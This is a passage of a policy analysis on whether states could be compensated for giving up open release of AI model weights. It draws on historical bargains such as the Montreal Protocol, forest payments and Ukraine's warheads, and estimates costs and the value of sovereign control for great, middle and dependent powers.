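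The security guarantee was much weaker. In a memorandum signed in Budapest in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about those commitments. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for a breach. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and did not attend the consultations Ukraine called for, then launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

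Ukraine sent warheads to Russia in batches matched by deliveries of reactor fuel, so each side could stop if the other did. The Budapest memorandum's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, and by 1996 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke it. A state paid every quarter not to release models openly would be in a stronger position, since its developers could resume publishing if the payments stopped. But if it gave up open release in exchange for a promise of permanent access to American closed models, its position would be closer to Ukraine's under the memorandum.

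### A hundred billion dollars a year

These bargains had one payer or a few dozen. The best-known test of a collective promise is rich countries' 2009 pledge to provide developing countries with $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They provided about $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021, a combined shortfall of about $27 billion, and first met the target in 2022. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to OECD figures that Weise (2026) reports in *Rich countries meet climate aid goal but face pressure*.

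The money came two years late, and much of it was not in the form a recipient government might have expected. The total includes loans, and in 2024 it also included $30.5 billion of private finance, according to eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. In *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, Eurodad complains that the growth has come from private money and development banks, not from more aid between governments. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, less than in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

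The 2009 promise did not set a share for each donor, so no single government had broken it when the total fell short. The recipients also could not withhold anything in response. Rich countries have since promised $300 billion a year by 2035, but new pledges of public money fell by more than 70% in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). A releaser state would be wise to accept a collective pledge only if it named each payer's share and excluded loans and private investment, neither of which would compensate its government.

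### Which conditions would hold for open release?

The ozone bargain worked best, but it had several advantages, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered most. The other cases show what happens to a bargain when some of those advantages are missing.

| Bargain | Did payment cover the loss? | Was there a substitute? | Did outsiders lose anything? | Was a breach easy to see? | Did restraint last? |
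|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuní oil | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes, other chemicals | Yes, trade in CFCs | Usually | Yes |
| Guyana's forest | Unclear | No | No | Mostly | While paid; disputed afterwards |
| Indonesia's forest | No | No | No | Yes, but not its cause | Partly |
| Ukraine's warheads | In money, partly; in security, no | No | Yes, through isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Open release | Nobody has agreed a price | For some users | Chips, for some countries | Yes, but too late | Untried |

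An ozone-style payment for extra costs would be hard to calculate. Auditors could estimate the cloud business that Moonshot would lose, or the cost of the servers it would need to sell its model through an API instead. Nobody can put a price on the influence China gains when foreign start-ups build on Qwen, and Beijing would have every reason to exaggerate it. Even an agreed formula would not guarantee payment. Ecuador asked for half of a loss that anyone could calculate from the oil price, but no government was obliged to pay a share.

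The payers would also have to know what the state would have published without the money. Indonesia's baseline was a crude average of past years, and open models don't have even that. A forest country could be paid for trees that no rancher could reach. Similarly, if Beijing were paid for each strong model that wasn't released openly, it could collect for the Doubao models, which ByteDance already keeps closed.

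Closed models can replace open ones in many uses, though not for a hospital that has to keep patient records on its own machines. The larger difference from CFCs is who profits from the replacement. Some of the companies that made CFCs also sold the replacements, so they could recover what they gave up through those sales. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models openly, many of their foreign users would move to American companies, and the payment would have to cover that lost business as well as the cost of switching.

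A trade penalty would be harder to design for open models than it was for CFCs. A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost customers for its chemicals, but open weights are free and cross borders without passing through customs. Members could ban products built on a forbidden model, but this would hurt the businesses that used the model more than the state that allowed its release. Withholding chips would be a stronger penalty, though it would do little against China or the United States.

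Detecting a forbidden release wouldn't require satellites. But Norway could see Guyana's forest losses rise towards 0.1% and reduce the payment while nearly all the forest was still standing. A single upload releases a model completely, so the penalty for releasing one model can't rise gradually, as it could with each hectare of forest lost.

A penalty could still rise from one model to the next, because a state with capable developers will have another model to withhold next year. The size of the penalty would matter more than it did for forests. Suppose a state receives $10 billion a quarter, and releasing one forbidden model would bring it $25 billion in new business and influence. It would come out $15 billion ahead if it lost only the next payment, but $15 billion behind if it lost a full year of payments. The payers would therefore have to be willing to stop several payments over one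 release. They would also have to resume paying afterwards, or the state would have no reason to withhold its next model.

Payers would do better to check before a model is published. Indonesia's agreement restricted licences, which a company needs before it starts felling, and China's draft export rules would create a similar step for model weights. Payers could ask for evidence that the commerce ministry had refused licences for models above an agreed level of capability, and stop paying as soon as it granted one, perhaps weeks before the upload. But district officials in Indonesia moved land out of the protected area, and a ministry that wanted both the money and the release could similarly decide that a model fell just below the agreed level. The payers would need their own testers, with access to the model while it was still on the developer's servers.

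## Could money make up for lost sovereign control?

Even if the payers' testers could catch a forbidden model before its release, the payers would still have to offer each state enough to make it hold back. A state that agreed not to release its models might lose customers, influence and some *sovereign control*, the ability to run, change and keep using AI systems without another country's permission. Money can replace lost sales fairly directly, but it is less clear that it can replace control.

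### What each state would have to be offered

A state that simply weighed gains against losses would accept a bargain if

p × M + A ≥ R + C

Here M is the sum promised each year and p is the chance that the state receives it. A is the value of any access the state gets to other countries' closed models. R is what the state would gain from letting its developers publish their models, minus the harm those models would do at home. C is the value of the control the state would lose.

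Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten releaser states and that release and control together are worth $10 billion a year to each. Each state thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid, and nobody offers any access. The payers then have to promise each state $20 billion a year for the offer to be worth $10 billion to it, which comes to $200 billion a year in total.

Under the windfall clause's schedule, a single firm would owe $200 billion only if it earned about $2.1 trillion in a year, which is 1.8% of gross world product (GWP) and more than eight times what Nvidia earns now. All $200 billion would go to ten governments, leaving nothing for the people the clause was meant to help. The $3 billion that the UN secretary-general wants for the Global Fund for AI would cover less than six days of payments at $200 billion a year.

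The $10 billion is invented, and so is the 50%. The table keeps the first number and varies the rest.

| Chance of payment | Value of access | Promise to each state | Total promised | Profit one firm would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2.1 trillion (1.8% of GWP) |
| 90% | nothing | $11 billion | $111 billion | $1.65 trillion (1.4%) |
| 50% | $4 billion | $12 billion | $120 billion | $1.7 trillion (1.5%) |
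| 5% | nothing | $200 billion | $2 trillion | $11.1 trillion (9.7%) |

Raising the chance of payment to 90% cuts the required payment by almost half but the required profit by only about a fifth, because a firm owes very little under the clause until its profits pass 1% of gross world product.

The 5% row is probably the most realistic for a windfall pledge, because the state gets money only if the windfall happens and the firm then pays. If there is a 10% chance of a windfall and a 50% chance that the firm would then pay, the state has a 5% chance of being paid.

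In reality, the ten states would not have the same reservation price, so equal payments might fail. Suppose nine of them would accept $6 billion a year and the tenth wants $46 billion. The total is still $100 billion. But if each state is promised $20 billion, which it values at $10 billion, nine accept and the tenth keeps releasing its models openly. To win over all ten, the payers would have to promise the tenth $92 billion and the others $12 billion each, and justify the difference to the nine.

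### What governments already spend

National AI budgets give some idea of what governments will pay for their own AI. In November 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, asked the National Assembly for 21.3 trillion won, about $16 billion, to spend on AI, chips and data centres in 2027. That is nearly twice the 2026 figure, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). It is more than the $10 billion in the example, but much of it would go to chipmaking, which Korea would want to support anyway.

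A separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a frontier AI project is closer to a payment for control. The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The government will take shares in return so that the public gets part of any profit, and participating companies must match its funding.

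Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen, about $6.2 billion, over five years to a domestic model built by a SoftBank-led consortium. The first 387.3 billion yen is for fiscal 2026, and later funding depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*).

India's spending figures depend largely on what is counted. In March 2024 the government approved 10,371.92 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, for a five-year IndiaAI Mission, according to the Press Information Bureau. Spending has been far slower than that total suggests. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to 800 crore during the year, and set aside 1,000 crore, roughly $110 million, for 2026–27. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives these yearly amounts. The government plans a second mission with more money, according to Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission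 2.0 with bigger funding*. In July 2026 the cabinet also approved 1.27 lakh crore rupees for the chip industry, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is 127 times the AI mission's 2026–27 budget, though the chip money covers more than one year.

European and Gulf announcements tend to mix public and private money. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres. The same week, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, most of it from companies and foreign investors. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30 billion to €50 billion of that. The Emirati money would build data centres in France, under French law, so it is poor evidence of what the Emirates would pay to control their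 own AI.

A government's AI budget can be larger than the payment it would want for giving up open release. Korea's $3.5 billion should buy a model, chips and trained engineers, and Korea would keep all of them even if it promised never to publish the weights. Governments also spend on AI to create jobs and exports.

Budgets can also understate how much a government values control. If Korean officials thought the frontier project had a one in four chance of catching up with the best models, they would have to value success at about $14 billion to justify spending $3.5 billion, ignoring any profit on the shares. A government may also spend little because it can download good models free. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, made a similar point in its 2024 *Geopolitical Considerations*, which says that countries able to use American open models may not want to pay for a model industry of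 their own. India could therefore value control highly despite its small AI budget, and it might have to spend much more if the free models stopped coming.

### What control gives a state

In June 2026, a US order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order, and its other models stayed available.

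The order was a response to a suspected way around the model's safeguards, not to anything the customers who lost service had done. Allied countries were not exempt. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and general access to Fable returned only at the end of the month.

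Losing one company's best model for two or three weeks is a nuisance for most offices, but it could be far worse for a tax authority in filing season or an army at war. A state with the weights on its own computers would not have lost service. A government should therefore allow for interruptions when it values an offer of access. If access is worth $4 billion in a normal year and the state expects to be without it a tenth of the time, that suggests a value of $3.6 billion. The true value is probably lower, because a foreign government is most likely to cut off access during a dispute, when the state may need the model most.

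In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a set of proposals to the G7 group of rich democracies, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues are mainly concerned with continuity of access to AI. They call this access "fragile and reversible" and want binding access rights, continuity clauses and more than one supplier.

Control also matters for secrecy. A ministry that uses a foreign closed model has to send its data to a foreign company. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei add that the ministry cannot oversee what happens inside the model and may lose service at any time. According to Cheung and Wang, Zhang and Xu think a domestic closed model would solve the first two problems but not the third. That seems too pessimistic, because a government can require a domestic developer to give it a copy of the weights without releasing them publicly. Its banks and army can then run the model offline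 and fine-tune it on classified records.

Publishing a model's weights can make a state less secure. China's draft export rules would bar developers from exporting large models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and would restrict models of any size trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). NTIA warned that foreign armies could build on American open models without the developers finding out. The security argument therefore mostly supports holding weights, and for the strongest models it may count against publishing them.

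Having the weights also makes it easier to adapt a model to local needs. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Some closed providers let customers fine-tune their models, but the provider decides which changes to allow, and a customised version can become unavailable when the provider retires the base model. Bioni and colleagues want governments to spend more on lighter open models for local languages and for particular fields, such as health or justice. Many of these would be too weak to fall under an agreement on dangerous models, so states could keep sharing them.

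An open model also strengthens a government's bargaining position when it buys access to a closed one. Suppose a ministry pays an American provider $50 million a year and could run an open model itself for $60 million. If the two are equally good, the provider can't charge much more than $60 million without losing the ministry's business. If the best open models fall years behind, that limit disappears. The same applies to terms other than price. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use the sharing of AI's benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A country that had granted access as compensation could threaten to withdraw it in the next trade negotiation.

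### What open release does for China

China wants customers and independence like any other country, but American chip controls give it extra reasons to release models openly. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. Chinese companies cannot buy enough of the best hardware, so they let developers around the world improve their models for free.

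Published weights also help China's chipmakers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Nvidia also has an advantage in CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. When a Chinese developer publishes a model, Huawei and its competitors can tune their chips and software to run it well. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, though factories still can't make enough of the chips.

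Releasing models openly may also give a state influence. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it with the development bank that Beijing launched a decade earlier, except that the main benefit is access to models, which countries can already download. Zhang argues that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. He may be overconfident, since a developer in Brazil can fine-tune Qwen without adopting China's views on regulation. Still, Chinese officials may believe it, which would raise the minimum payment they would accept to stop releasing models openly.

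China could keep some of these advantages without publishing model weights. DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights under a confidentiality agreement, and ministries could have their own copies. Beijing could also share weights with friendly governments, though every extra copy would make a leak more likely. But China would lose the outside developers who improve its models and the goodwill of the start-ups that download them. It would therefore lose mainly influence and free labour, and little control over the AI it uses at home. In the formula, R would be large and C fairly small. A negotiator should make sure that Beijing does not charge for the same influence under both R and C.

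### Does sovereignty have a price?

A government might reject the whole calculation if it sees control over AI as essential to national survival, because C then has no upper limit and no sum of money is enough. Chinese doctrine partly reflects this thinking. Webster quotes Xi Jinping's 2014 formula that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". On that view, wealth cannot compensate for insecurity, because an insecure country may lose that wealth.

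A more practical version of the argument is that cash is useful only if it can buy what the state has lost. If an American order cuts off a country's hospitals from an AI service that no one else sells, the country's government can't use last year's payment to replace it.

States do sell parts of their sovereignty, however. Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau, three independent Pacific countries, have given the United States responsibility for their defence and the right to keep other countries' forces out. In return, the United States protects them and lets their citizens live and work in the US. In 2024 Congress also approved about $7 billion for them over 20 years. Djibouti rents land to the American, French and Chinese armed forces.

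Money has also failed to make up for lost sovereign control. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against letting the US Navy keep its base at Subic Bay for another ten years, although the United States had offered about $200 million a year. In 2014 the Philippines, worried about China, agreed to let American forces use its bases again and charged no rent. Denmark turned down $100 million in gold for Greenland in 1946, but in 1951 it let the United States operate bases there as part of NATO's defence.

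In the Danish and Philippine cases, governments made concessions in exchange for protection that they would not make for cash. They were also more willing to grant limited rights than to sell land outright. A promise not to publish certain models resembles a base agreement more than a sale of territory, since the state keeps its developers and could withdraw from the agreement. But it might not regain its former users, who could have settled on another country's models by then.

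Governments also behave as if control over AI has a finite value. Korea and Japan both describe their models as ways to depend less on foreigners, yet both are buying the chips from an American company. To avoid every such dependency, they would have to make chips, chipmaking machines and much else at home, and neither seems willing to pay for that. They may not accept unlimited dependence, but their accepting some shows that C has a limit for them.

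One could estimate how much money would make up for lost control the way an insurance company would. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $100 billion. Its average loss is $2 billion a year, and a cautious government might pay $5 billion a year to avoid the risk. It should then accept somewhat more than $5 billion a year to bear it. But the probability is very hard to estimate, and the payment would not help during a cut-off if the government had already spent it on roads. The government would have to spend it beforehand on something that would keep working during the cut-off.

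### Buying a closed model of one's own

A closed national model is the obvious thing to buy, since a state that had one would give up publication and keep control.

Japan's project shows roughly how this might work. Noetra, a company owned by 44 Japanese firms including Sony, NEC and Honda, plans to build models for factories and robots on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. It plans to make the models widely available to Japanese companies, subject to security rules under the country's foreign trade law, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Noetra's president wants to offer the world a "third choice" besides American and Chinese AI. Japanese manufacturers could benefit whether or not Noetra ever publishes the weights for everyone.

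In the illustrative bargain, each state expects to receive an average of $10 billion a year. Korea's frontier project will cost about $7 billion if companies match the government's $3.5 billion. A state that reliably received $10 billion a year could fund a project of that size annually and have about $3 billion left to compensate developers who could no longer release their models openly.

But the money would have to come early. A state that stopped relying on foreign open models today would need a replacement before those models became obsolete, and replacements take time to build. Japan's new computing centre in Sakai, for example, is not due until 2028. A windfall pledge that might pay in the 2060s could not finance the replacement. Banks would be unlikely to lend against such a pledge, because it has only a small chance of paying anything.

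More money might not produce a good enough model. Korea began by having several teams compete for government chips, and the losers dropped out. Nam reports that the companies told the government this approach would not get them to the frontier, which is why it now wants to pool resources. Even $10 billion a year is less than 3% of what the four big American companies spent on AI in 2025. A national model two years behind the frontier may be good enough for processing tax returns, but less suited to finding flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker with a better model finds them.

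The chips would still come from abroad. If Washington cut off sales, a Korean data centre could keep running its existing models, which is much better than losing an API overnight. But the models would fall behind as other countries moved to newer hardware. China already faces this problem, and money can't solve it while chip companies aren't allowed to sell.

Countries could share the cost. Bioni and colleagues suggest that G7 members and similar economies develop frontier models together, starting with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. Five governments that each contributed as much as Korea would together have more than $17 billion. The country with the computers could cut off the other four, so each would probably want its own copy of the finished weights, and five copies would be harder to protect from theft than one.

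Money for national models, like other aid for building AI, could lead more states, perhaps Japan and Korea, to release their models openly. The payers would therefore want those states to promise in advance not to do so.

A national model also gives control to a government rather than to the country's people. Today a student in Seoul or a newspaper in Warsaw can download a strong model and run it without asking anyone. With a closed national model, they would need permission from the developer or the state. A democratic government might grant it freely, but an authoritarian one could be paid for giving up open release and also gain more power over its citizens. The formula omits this harm to citizens because the government does not bear it.

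### Great powers

China would mainly want compensation for losing influence and outside help, but its government is rich enough that $10 billion a year would make little difference. It would probably prefer advanced chips, which it can't get with money alone and which Washington least wants to provide.

States might withhold some models without being paid. The Chinese researcher Huang Li, whose work Cheung and Wang describe, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Beijing could also define its largest models using its draft export list, which covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations, those with more than two trillion parameters, and those among the world's ten most capable, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models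 abroad, state media says*. But open models would get automatic licences, so these limits would not restrain anyone yet.

Paying the United States makes even less sense. A windfall would probably come from American companies, which Congress can already tax, so Washington would gain little from a share of it. In 2024 NTIA expected open American models to attract foreign developers, help the United States set international norms and strengthen its alliances. Money is a poor substitute for any of these benefits. The most valuable thing the United States and China could offer each other is probably restraint in releasing their own models. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, so Beijing would give up more in such an exchange and might want chips or market access to make up the difference.

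### Middle powers

Money could do more for countries such as France, South Korea and Japan. They have engineers, companies and reliable electricity, but not enough capital to keep up with American spending. A payment could fund closed models that would preserve their control, especially if several of these countries worked together.

A deal with France would be the most urgent, because Mistral already publishes models. The French government would want compensation for Mistral's lost users, early money for computing power and a guaranteed supply of Nvidia chips. Korea and Japan would give up more future releases than current ones, so bringing them in should cost less now than after their models have attracted foreign developers. If China joined, all three countries would also lose Chinese open models, and their companies would have to pay for closed models or wait for the national ones.

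The Emirates are harder to classify. They have plenty of capital, so cash would matter little to them. Like China, they mainly want chips, but the United States is more willing to sell to them. A long-term agreement to supply chips, which would end if an Emirati developer published a forbidden model, could be worth more to them than any payment the windfall clause is likely to produce.

### Dependent states

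Dependent states, which have no say in the bargain, could keep and adapt the models they had already downloaded but would lose access to later ones. Donors are unlikely to give Kenya enough money to replace those with a national frontier model. Even India set aside only about $110 million for its AI mission in 2026–27.

Cheap access to closed models would replace much of the practical benefit of open ones, but not the control. A subsidy that depended on one foreign supplier could leave a country more exposed than before. A government could reduce this risk by using two suppliers. When Fable 5 went offline in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, and Anthropic thought GPT-5.5 could also do what had alarmed the government. But an order covering every American company would have stopped both, so the second supplier should be in another country.

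A continuity clause could oblige a provider to give notice, say a year, before ending service to a ministry or a hospital. The provider's government would also have to sign it, since Anthropic had only hours to comply with the June order, regardless of its contracts. A stronger guarantee would place a copy of the closed model on locked servers inside the dependent state, which could keep using it if the connection were cut. The developer would worry about theft, and if someone stole the weights and posted them online, the agreement would have caused the kind of release it was meant to prevent.
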